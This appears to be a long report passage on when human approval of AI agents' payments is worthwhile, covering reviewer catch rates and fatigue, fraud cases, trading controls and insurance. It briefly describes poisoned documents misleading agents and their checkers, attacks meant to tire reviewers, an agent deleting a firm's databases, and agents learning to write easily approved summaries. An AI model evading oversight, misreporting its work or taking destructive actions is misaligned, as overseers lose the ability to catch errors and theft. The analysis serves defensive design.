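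How much a person adds after the check depends on whether they notice things the check misses. Anthropic's check is given the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. This makes it harder for a poisoned document or a persuasive agent to mislead the check, which partly answers the worry that a hidden instruction would fool both the agent and its checker. But the check also cannot tell where a detail came from, so a payment check built this way could not tell whether an account number came from the supplier's contract or from yesterday's email. A person who looks that up could stop payments the check cannot, but one who only rereads the request will probably add little.

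### Fraud that people approve today

Criminals already steal large sums through payments that people approve. In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious until a video call with the financial chief and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes, or realistic imitations made with AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee then sent the criminals $25.6 million in 15 transfers. The money went to five bank accounts over a week, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post.

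The average transfer was $1.7 million, so any sensible threshold would have required a person to approve each one. But the employee made all 15 decisions based on the same fraudulent call, so 15 approvals protected the firm little more than one would have. A second approver who had not been on the call, and who phoned the chief financial officer on a known number, would probably have uncovered the fraud.

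Most such fraud is simpler. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a supplier or manager, or take over a real email account, to get a payment sent to their own bank account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023. The average loss was about $123,000. Some victims were individuals buying homes. The figures cover only reported cases and leave out attempts that someone stopped, so they can't be used to calculate the share of attempts caught.

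AFP (2026), a January survey of 465 corporate treasury staff by the Association for Financial Professionals, comes closer. It found that 74% of their organisations had experienced email fraud in 2025. About 20 of every 100 attempts at payments fraud succeed, according to AFP, so firms' defences together stop about 80%. That is better than any group of reviewers did in the experiments, but it combines the work of banks, software and several employees, and firms can count only the attempts they know about.

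In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations confirm transfer requests by phoning the payee on a number from official records, and 94% also require a senior manager to sign off on transactions above a threshold. Call-backs are rated very effective by 63%, but sign-off by only 52%. These ratings are opinions, and AFP did not measure how many frauds each control stops.

Two cases in the survey suggest why the call-back rates higher. In one, a scammer took over a supplier's email account and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "with all approval steps". Each approver presumably saw the same convincing invoice, so extra signatures added little. In the other, an employee phoned to confirm new bank details but used the number in the fraudster's email. The company avoided a loss because the fraudster's account could not accept a wire transfer.

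Firms sometimes recover stolen money but can't rely on it. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze 58% of it. Those cases included several kinds of fraud and were probably the more promising ones, because a freeze only works while the money is still in an account. In the AFP survey, 30% of the organisations that experienced fraud recovered more than three quarters of what they lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

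### What raises the catch rate

The testers' results suggest that people catch more when they see fewer requests, but cutting the number does not always help. In Yan's permission experiment, a second group had an AI reviewer that allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 bad ones, to a person. This group approved 46% of the bad actions, compared with 40% for the group that reviewed everything. Going from 18 requests to 10 may be too small a cut to help, though going from 450 a day to 5 could help a great deal.

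A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received about 11 requests on average and did worst, blocking only about 40% of the bad actions. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask each time, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the bad actions. They may have assumed that any action that got past their rules was acceptable, though the experiment did not test this. OpenAI and Wagman expect users to approve rules in advance instead of individual purchases, but this result suggests they may not be better protected.

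People also seem to look more closely when the stakes are higher. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked high-value work more carefully and accepted lower quality when in a hurry. These are self-reports, and high stakes did not prevent Arup from losing $25.6 million. Reviewers may be more willing to check when the stakes are high, but they still need something to check against.

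Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a fault that made a test fail, and sometimes a fault that passed every available test. Participants readily found the faults that failed a test. They often missed the ones that passed, yet remained highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. A false invoice that matches a real order is a similarly silent fault, and rereading it more carefully may not expose it.

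Independent information can make a silent fault visible. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes a person who received an urgent, perfectly worded payment request that appeared to come from their boss, who was sitting beside them. In a case from the FBI's report, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in April 2025. The FBI had asked for a freeze on that account a month earlier because of another theft, so the receiving bank queried the transfer and the city's bank recalled the money. The city's staff could not have learned of the earlier theft from the invoice.

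An approval screen can supply some of this information, such as whether the supplier's bank details have changed, who last confirmed them and how much the firm usually pays. In coding tools, approval has failed where such information was missing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and attributed 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do.

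More time helps partly because it lets the reviewer find independent information. AFP advises firms to set standard turnaround times, allow longer before paying and examine emergency requests closely. A slower review costs more but can still break even on smaller payments. If a call-back takes ten minutes, costs $10 and stops 80% of bad payments, a rate borrowed from the survey's figure for all defences together, its break-even payment is $2,500, compared with $2,950 for a two-minute review at the testers' catch rate.

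Call-backs pay best where a thief has to reveal something, such as a new bank account. Suppose ten of the example firm's $10,000 payments each month go to new or changed bank details. Phoning those suppliers costs $100. If the calls stop 80% of the $2,000 monthly loss from theft, they save $1,600, a net gain of $1,500. Having someone glance at all 100 large payments has a net gain of only $340. The calls would not catch the agent's ordinary mistakes, which need a different check, such as comparing the invoice with the order.

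### How overseeing agents wears reviewers down

The tester study covered single sessions, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 11,429 reviews from a seven-month period to follow 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell by 22%, and those whose approval rate rose most cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

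The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their work with less effort. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of the code's quality, although they think habit better explains the fall in comments. A firm monitoring its own payment approvals would have the same problem, since the approval rate could rise either because the agent is improving or because the reviewer has stopped reading.

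Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of research into automation to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and becomes worse at spotting errors. An accounts clerk who no longer matches invoices to orders could forget what a suspicious one looks like. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train agents, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve. The paper warns that this could happen but does not measure it.

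Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A thief might send dozens of small, ordinary requests before a false $10,000 invoice. This would gain the thief little against reviewers like the testers. If the agent tries to pay 2% of false invoices, lowering the reviewer's catch rate from 17% to 5% raises the thief's average earnings per invoice only from $166 to $190. The tactic could increase losses more at a firm whose reviewer is normally careful.

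Some evidence suggests that experienced users change how they oversee agents instead of giving up oversight. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that these users automatically approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. For an hour-long coding task, interrupting may work better than approving each step. It is much less useful for a single payment, which may be irreversible by the time anyone objects.

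People may also be worst at noticing the most serious failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate failures by agents, and the ones they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who had not. The study did not test whether anyone actually noticed the failures, but the ratings suggest that reviewers could benefit from seeing examples of what they are meant to catch.

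Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, including rotating reviewers, letting them review related actions as a batch, and ensuring that they don't benefit from approval. Their most useful proposal for the break-even calculation is to plant known errors among the agent's requests and count how many the reviewer stops. This measures the catch rate, which a firm's accounts do not show. Twenty planted false invoices would usually distinguish a reviewer who stops half from one who stops 14%, and at $2 a review they would cost $40 to check. The firm would have to make sure that its systems could not pay the planted invoices.

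Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making bad invoices less rare. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the results into a performance target. Reviewers might then learn to recognise the planted invoices without getting better at spotting real errors.

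## Count the cost of waiting, market by market

So far the worked example has counted only the cost of the reviewer's two minutes. The payment also has to wait until the reviewer gets to it, and that delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. Suppose the delay, d in the break-even condition, costs $5 a payment instead of zero. Each review then costs the firm $7, and the break-even payment rises from $800 to $2,800.

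If the reviewer stops half of the bad $10,000 payments, review is still worthwhile after counting the cost of waiting, but the monthly gain falls from $1,800 to $1,300. If the reviewer stops only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a monthly gain of $480 becomes a loss of $20.

### How waiting costs money

A buyer who waits may miss a price. If one approval in 100 comes after a supplier's quote has expired, and the replacement costs $500 more, waiting costs an average of $5 per approval. Ordinary price movements matter less, because waiting costs nothing on average when a price is as likely to fall as to rise. But underpriced offers go to faster buyers, so the offers left when the approval arrives are more often overpriced.

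In fast markets, the loss from waiting grows with the size of the payment. Like the loss from wrong refusals discussed earlier, it can therefore become so high that no payment of any size is worth reviewing.

Waiting can also leave an agent idle in the middle of a longer job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code usually worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but that the longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months. If an agent stops three minutes into such a job to ask permission to buy a $1 data file, and its user approves it an hour later, the job finishes an hour late. The cost of that delay depends on the value of the job, which may be far more than $1. A firm can avoid much of this cost by letting the agent do other work while it waits, or by approving a budget before the job starts.

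The sale may also fall through. A shopper who sees the request hours later may no longer want the item, or the shop may have sold out.

### What people do when approval slows them

Claude Code users can turn approval off, so their behaviour shows how much they dislike waiting. Nearly half of active command-line users have given some commands standing permission to run. Anthropic says that in June 2026 the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

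Nearly all of these permissions were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in effect allows every command, because the agent can write the program itself. Telling a shopping agent not to ask again about purchases from a large online marketplace is a similar mistake, since the marketplace sells almost everything. When Anthropic's automated check is on, it ignores such broad permissions, and a payment system could do the same.

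People who tire of approval requests may switch them off, leaving the firm with no control at all. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's check because constant requests were pushing its engineers to do this. The check blocks at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. It hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so most work never waits for a person.

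Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Part of this difference may arise because experienced developers were more likely to switch, and they probably ship more code whatever setting they use. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

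Suppose half of the developers are new and half are experienced, they use the check at those two rates, and the experienced ones ship 50% more code. The check's users would then ship about 10% more than everyone else even if the check did nothing. For experience to explain the whole 25%, experienced developers would have to ship almost three times as much as new ones. So the check probably does save time, but by less than 25%, unless its users also differ in ways that hide some of the benefit. A firm could measure the saving by giving the check to half of its teams at random.

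The gain for a firm that makes payments would probably be smaller. A coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times an hour, while the example firm's reviewer delays only 100 of its 10,000 payments. Coding mistakes are also easier to undo than mistaken payments. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, and many payments would fall into that group.

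### Six markets compared

Five features of a market affect the break-even condition and so determine how much human approval is worthwhile. A bad payment loses more when it is large or the buyer cannot reverse it. Exposure to thieves raises the chance that a payment is bad. Delay costs more in fast-moving markets. Good automated limits stop bad payments before a person sees them, leaving fewer for the person to catch.

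The entries below are rough, and every market has exceptions.

| Market | Usual payment | Time before waiting costs money | Can the buyer undo it? | Exposure to thieves | Automated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading | Thousands of dollars | Milliseconds | Rarely | Low | Strong, and required by law |
| Online advertising auctions | Under a cent to a few dollars | About a tenth of a second | No | Medium | Good caps on spending |
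| Cloud services and data | Under a cent to thousands of dollars | Seconds to hours | Can stop future charges | Medium | Good if the cap stops the spending |
| Consumer shopping | Tens of dollars | Minutes to days | Often, by card | Medium | Fair |
| Supplier payments | Hundreds to many thousands of dollars | Days | Rarely, by bank transfer | High | Fair |
| Property deals | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Days to weeks | Rarely | High | Weak |

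### Securities trading

Stock markets have the longest experience with software that commits money faster than people can check it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, noted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that a trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. It gave the example of a faulty program that keeps sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, which is how long the example firm's reviewer spends on one payment, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

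The SEC required brokers to apply automated limits before an order reaches the market, but it did not require a person to approve orders. The rule ended naked access, in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

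Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a year after the rule took effect. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight updated the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that, on the missed server, switched on a function Knight had abandoned in 2003. That function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

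While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's software made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Having a person approve the customers' orders would not have prevented this, because all 212 were genuine and the fault arose after the point at which the person would have checked them.

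Knight relied on people to watch its overall position, and they could not act in time. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building. Their monitoring tool raised no alarm, did not show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which triggered the old function on those servers too.

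Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. At the percentage loss Knight took on the full position, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000. The account also held shares from other sources, so a hard stop at $2 million might sometimes have interrupted normal trading.

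The SEC estimated that the controls would cost the average broker about $82,000 a year once they were in place. Several brokers said this was far too low, and one put the cost of technology alone at more than $2 million a year. Even at $2 million, the controls would have paid for themselves at Knight if they prevented one such loss every 230 years. They are harder to justify for small firms, which have less to lose. Some told the SEC that the extra delay from a broker's checks would make their trading strategies unworkable. The SEC adopted the rule while accepting that it might harm small brokers.

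Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The industry kept trading without a person approving each order. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (June 2026) described today's stock markets as highly automated and fast, and proposed only conforming changes to the rule on limits.

People still help set the limits. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms that set limits that are unreasonable for their business, or that have no proper procedure for approving changes to them during the day. The example firm could similarly use its reviewer to decide whether the agent may exceed a weekly cap or pay a new supplier.

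But limits work better for shares than they would for invoices. A share has a public price, so software can reject an order far from it, while the right price for a consultant's report is a matter of judgement. A thief also cannot add their own bank account to a stock exchange order, as they can to a false invoice. And financial firms give most of their AI less freedom than trading programs have. Gong cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which 55% of AI uses at financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous.

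### Advertising, cloud services and data

Websites sell much of their advertising space by auction while the page loads, too quickly for a person to approve each bid. Advertisers instead set a maximum bid and a daily budget. A single bad bid costs almost nothing, and the budget limits the loss from repeated ones. But a budget doesn't ensure that the advertising is worthwhile. Someone comparing sales with advertising costs once a week could have noticed that the heavy advertising by Claude Fable 5.2's businesses, described earlier, was not.

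Purchases of data can be even smaller. Gong imagines one agent buying from another, such as a research agent that decides it needs another dataset or a compliance agent that needs a check against a sanctions list. At the x402 prices given earlier, reviewing each purchase would cost far more than it could save. With a cap of $50 a day and a weekly review, the firm could lose at most $350 before anyone looked.

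Cloud computing needs a cap because a rented server keeps charging until someone switches it off, so one mistaken purchase can run up a bill for weeks. A budget that only sends an email when the firm overspends has the same weakness as Knight's warnings. If the cap stops the agent from renting more servers, the firm can let the agent buy without waiting for approval, and a person need only approve requests to raise the cap.

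### Consumer shopping

Since September 2019, European rules have required many online payers to prove who they are, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Commission's *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) concluded that this had significantly reduced fraud but was harder to introduce than expected. In 2024 payment fraud was about 0.002% of the value of transactions, according to the EBA (2025), the EU's banking regulator. These checks still worked against the kinds of fraud they were designed to stop, but thieves were increasingly manipulating payers into making the payments themselves.

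The extra step also loses sales. According to an older figure from the fraud-prevention company Ravelin, reported by FF News, shops lost 19% of the transactions they sent for confirmation, even at banks with modern methods. Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026) says the clothes retailer ASOS cut its requests for confirmation by 83% and held failures and abandoned purchases to 3%. Ravelin and Forter both sell fraud checks, so they have a reason to stress the cost of asking everyone to confirm.

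Even at the lower figure, confirmation is expensive. A shop that earns a 10% profit on each sale and loses 3% of the customers it asks to confirm loses 30 cents of profit for every $100 of sales. Fraud on European cards was 0.031% of their value in the first half of 2023, as The Paypers reported, or about 3 cents per $100. Stopping all of that fraud would save about a tenth of the profit lost. This comparison makes confirmation look worse than it is, because fraud would be higher without it and some of the lost customers are thieves or come back later. But it does explain why a shop would prefer to ask only about suspicious purchases.

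Confirming who is paying also differs from judging whether a purchase is sensible. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to the second question because it describes a market where nobody approved anything. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and their answers became instructions for their agents. For a week the agents advertised belongings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

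Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one counted. In two copies, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12 and the average about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

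The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred what Haiku got them. Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices. A better model would have helped these people more than a chance to approve each deal, since they would probably have approved the worse prices.

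Approval would have caught some other mistakes. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he would surely have refused. But a $2 review of a $20 purchase pays for itself only if one deal in five is worthless to the buyer and the buyer stops half of those. The results contain no evidence that so many deals were worthless.

This was an easy test for agents. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, nobody was trying to steal, and the $100 budgets kept any loss small. Anthropic says in a footnote that the lack of human involvement does not reflect how it thinks people should use agents in the real world. 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, but they work for an AI company, so their answers are weak evidence about other shoppers.

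### Supplier payments and property deals

Supplier payments can usually wait. An invoice often allows 30 days, so delay costs almost nothing if the agent asks for approval when the invoice arrives instead of on the day it is due. The main exception is a discount for early payment. If a supplier offers 2% off for payment within ten days, missing the discount on a $10,000 invoice costs $200. If slow approval causes the firm to miss one such discount in 40, the average cost is the $5 assumed above.

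The European figures also suggest that the worked example may assume too much theft. In the first half of 2023, fraud was 0.001% of the value of bank transfers, about a thirtieth of the rate for cards. The example firm loses $2,000 a month to theft on spending of $1.99 million, which is 0.1%, or 100 times the European rate. Some of that gap is plausible, because an agent that reads strangers' invoices may be easier to rob than a person, and the European rate already reflects the approvals and bank checks that payers use today. At the European rate, the firm would lose about $20 a month, and reviewing the $10,000 payments would gain about $800 a month before the cost of delay and $300 after it.

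Property is the clearest case for approval. A sale takes weeks, so an hour checking one payment delays nothing. If a $60 review stops half of bad payments, it pays for itself on a $400,000 house when the chance of a bad payment is above 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. Automated limits help little, because houses differ too much for software to rule out a bad purchase by price alone, and a cap high enough to allow the purchase would also allow the theft of the whole sum.

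## See how insurers price an agent's authority

Insurance can shift the break-even condition in either direction. It reduces the firm's loss when a bad payment goes through, which makes each review worth less. But if the insurer charges less to firms that review payments, reviewing also lowers the firm's premium. Which effect is larger depends on what insurers cover and what they ask about.

### Which policy would pay

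The example firm has two kinds of loss to insure, theft and its agent's mistakes, and no single ordinary policy clearly covers both. Chubb, a large insurer, warns that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once, including crime, cyber and professional liability.

Crime insurance is the most likely to pay for a theft. It commonly covers computer fraud, in which someone uses a computer to cause a transfer, and fraudulent instructions, in which someone poses as a person entitled to order one. Insurers have disputed whether this covers transfers made by a firm's own employee. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022) describes a case in which an employee of a company called Ernst received a false invoice by email, apparently from a superior, and told the bank to wire $200,000. The insurer refused to pay, arguing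 that the loss came from the employee's instruction to the bank and not directly from computer fraud. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, disagreed.

An agent that pays a false invoice is in much the same position as that employee, so the firm could use the ruling to argue for cover. The clause on fraudulent instructions might help less because, according to *Commercial Crime Policy Covers Loss Involving Fraudulent Email*, the policy's definition included messages that seemed to come from an employee, and a false invoice usually seems to come from a supplier.

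Some policies are also worded as if everyone involved were human. The insurance broker WTW (2026) says crime insurers continue to suggest that the use of AI will not defeat an otherwise valid claim, but it advises firms to check that their policy doesn't require a "natural person" (a human) to have given the false instruction. Crime policies also commonly define an employee as a natural person, so employee theft cover probably would not extend to an agent. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead.

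Cyber insurance often covers a loss only if there was a break-in. A prompt injection may not involve one, because the agent reads a document the firm gave it. For that reason, a lawyer at Lowenstein Sandler (2025) called these attacks a new grey area. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, says traditional cover may fall short without clear wording on AI, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

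Crime and cyber policies are even less likely to help when an agent pays an invoice twice or orders the wrong item, since there is no thief or intruder. The same problem arises outside payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes how a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases in nine seconds in April 2026, with no attack or malware.

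Professional liability insurance covers mistakes, but mainly those that harm a firm's clients. According to The Star, the broker Founder Shield writes AI malfunctions into such policies. An accounting firm whose agent pays clients' bills could use that cover, but the example firm spends its own money, so it has no client to make a claim. Its agent's mistakes cost an average of $3,980 a month and theft costs $2,000. A crime policy that paid for every theft would therefore cover only about a third of the expected loss.

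### Who excludes AI losses and who covers them

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. Rosanes lists the harms in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* as bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Sending money to the wrong supplier causes none of these, and general liability insurance would not normally have covered it even before the change.

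*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The standard wording clearly excluded three of the threats, while an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39. Berkley's wording applies to professional liability, so it could leave the accounting firm uninsured if its agent pays the wrong client's bill.

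At the same time, a small market has developed to cover AI losses. One company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), both insures and certifies AI agents. The table gives examples that Leung and colleagues found on both sides of the market in June 2026.

| Company | Position | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| W. R. Berkley | Excludes AI | Broad exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability |
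| AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial | Have filed AI exclusions | Full wording not always public |
| AIUC | Covers AI | Liability for agents' failures, up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Armilla | Covers AI | Liability for AI errors, up to $25 million |
| Munich Re | Covers AI | Backs a seller's guarantee of how well its AI performs |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Covers AI | Liability for small businesses |
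| Coalition | Covers AI | AI wording in cyber policies, and the cost of responding to deepfakes |

Liability policies pay when the insured company's AI harms someone else, so they suit a company that sells agents better than one that uses an agent to pay its bills. The company using the agent could still benefit if its provider is insured. In the earlier example, the provider's contract capped its liability at $12,000, a year's fees. A provider with $50 million of cover could afford to promise its customers more.

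Deepfake insurance has a similar gap. It may cover the cost of responding to a fake video of an executive, but reimbursement for stolen money still depends on the wording of the firm's crime policy. Arup's $25.6 million loss was stolen money.

Leung and colleagues worked from public materials, including marketing pages, rather than signed policies. Where a product had any visible position on a threat, it claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of cases, was unclear in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. They treat the 52.7% as an upper limit because a policy may cover less than advertised.

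They also found that no product expressly covers or excludes the combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to material from strangers, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices, sees the firm's accounts and sends payments usually has all three. Leung and colleagues argue that a firm should remove one of these features before relying on insurance. They add that the price of current products does not seem to depend on how a firm has set up its agent.

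### Policies that don't mention agents

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers and universities. Rosanes reports that most of this exposure is in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology liability policies.

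The figure describes where insurers' risk lies and is of little use for estimating how many losses go unpaid. A firm with such a policy might well collect, because the policy does not exclude losses caused by an agent, but the firm may have to argue its case first. The more important finding for the price of authority is that insurers have mostly not charged for this risk. If an insurer has not considered the agent, the firm's premium is the same whether the agent can spend $100 or $100,000.

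AIUC would gain if firms and insurers decided that ordinary policies were inadequate. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new products. Leung and colleagues also found many existing policies unclear about AI, but they counted threats and products rather than measuring the money at risk, so their results cannot confirm the 90% figure.

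The share may also be changing quickly. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from saying nothing about AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it.

### What insurers ask about limits and approval

Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that insurers pricing coverage for an agent should consider what authority the firm has given it, which approvals the firm requires and which systems the agent can change. Zhu's reason is that an agent's autonomy affects both how often claims occur and how large they are. The same model might be a modest risk when it drafts emails for a person to check and a large one when it controls a payment system.

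This is a proposal. No insurer appears to have published a price, application form or policy wording that ties the premium to an agent's spending limit or to human approval of its payments. Insurers may ask about both in private, since they negotiate many commercial policies individually, but a firm cannot look up how much a lower limit would reduce its premium.

AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, comes closest. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to build insurance, audits and certification together. The July 2026 version of the standard appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For each requirement, the standard lists controls that a company should have and others that it may have. To prevent unsafe actions by agents, a company should enforce "rate limits and transaction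 caps for autonomous tool use" and may also require human approval of sensitive operations. A company could therefore fully delegate payments and still follow the standard's main recommendations.

The order makes some sense for the example firm, since a cap takes no reviewer time and most of the firm's payments are too small to review. But the standard sets no limit on how high the cap may be, so a cap of $500,000 could count as much as one of $5,000. An insurer would need to know the size of the cap to set a premium. In the same submission, AIUC suggests that financial institutions and regulators track the largest sum an agent can move, how fast it can move money, and how long it takes to detect and reverse an error. AIUC also lists changes to transaction authority or approval thresholds as reasons to reassess an agent.

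Some insurance policies already require employees to confirm changed bank details by a separate call or email, and a firm that doesn't may lose its cover, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). If the example firm let its agent confirm new bank details itself, the insurer could argue that no employee had done so, and the firm might learn after a theft that it wasn't covered.

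### Pricing each task from the agent's log

To set a premium, an insurer must estimate how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. Researchers behind ARS, a proposed standard for transactions by agents, told Fortune (2026) that building accurate models of this risk would be the real bottleneck. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, by Binyan Xu and three colleagues, offers one such model, in which an insurer prices each task based on who the customer is, what the task is, and which actions the agent's log records.

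The model first gives each action a risk score. It rates how irreversible the action is, from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion, and multiplies that rating by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, how early in the task it acted, and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent from the log. Reading a file therefore always scores zero. The model then estimates the chance of a claim from the scores for the whole task, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions.

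The expected claim is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a loss, v is how well the log would support a claim, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the part of each loss the customer pays first) and C is the most the insurer will pay. E means the average over possible losses. If a thief takes $10,000 and the deductible is $500, the part in brackets is $9,500, unless the policy's limit is lower.

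The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

where θ is the insurer's margin, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the charge for carrying that tail risk.

An insurer can use this formula to price authority. In the earlier case, a thief empties the firm's $500,000 account once in ten years, an average loss of about $4,200 a month. The worst 5% of those 120 months is six months, including the month of the theft, so the average loss across those six is about $83,000. With λ at 0.3, one of the values the paper tests, the charge for tail risk is $25,000 a month. Adding the average loss brings the premium for this one risk to about $29,200 a month before the insurer's margin.

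If the firm limits what its agent can send to new suppliers to $20,000 a month, and the thief can take no more than that, the same calculation gives about $1,170, or 96% less. A real insurer would probably charge less than either figure, because it can pool many firms that thieves are unlikely to rob in the same month. The paper leaves failures that hit many customers at once to other arrangements, such as reinsurance or a public backstop.

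The model also uses the break-even condition to determine when to call for a review, but replaces the firm's avoided loss with the insurer's avoided claim.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs an update on a live database. Six of its first eight steps only read files, and the estimated chance of a loss stays at 4.7% during those steps. It rises to 5.9% when the agent edits the program and to 22.6% when it updates the database. With $29,200 at stake, the premium for the whole task is $12,324. The paper assumes a review for a coding customer costs $80, so a review just before the update would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a loss by about 0.3 percentage points.

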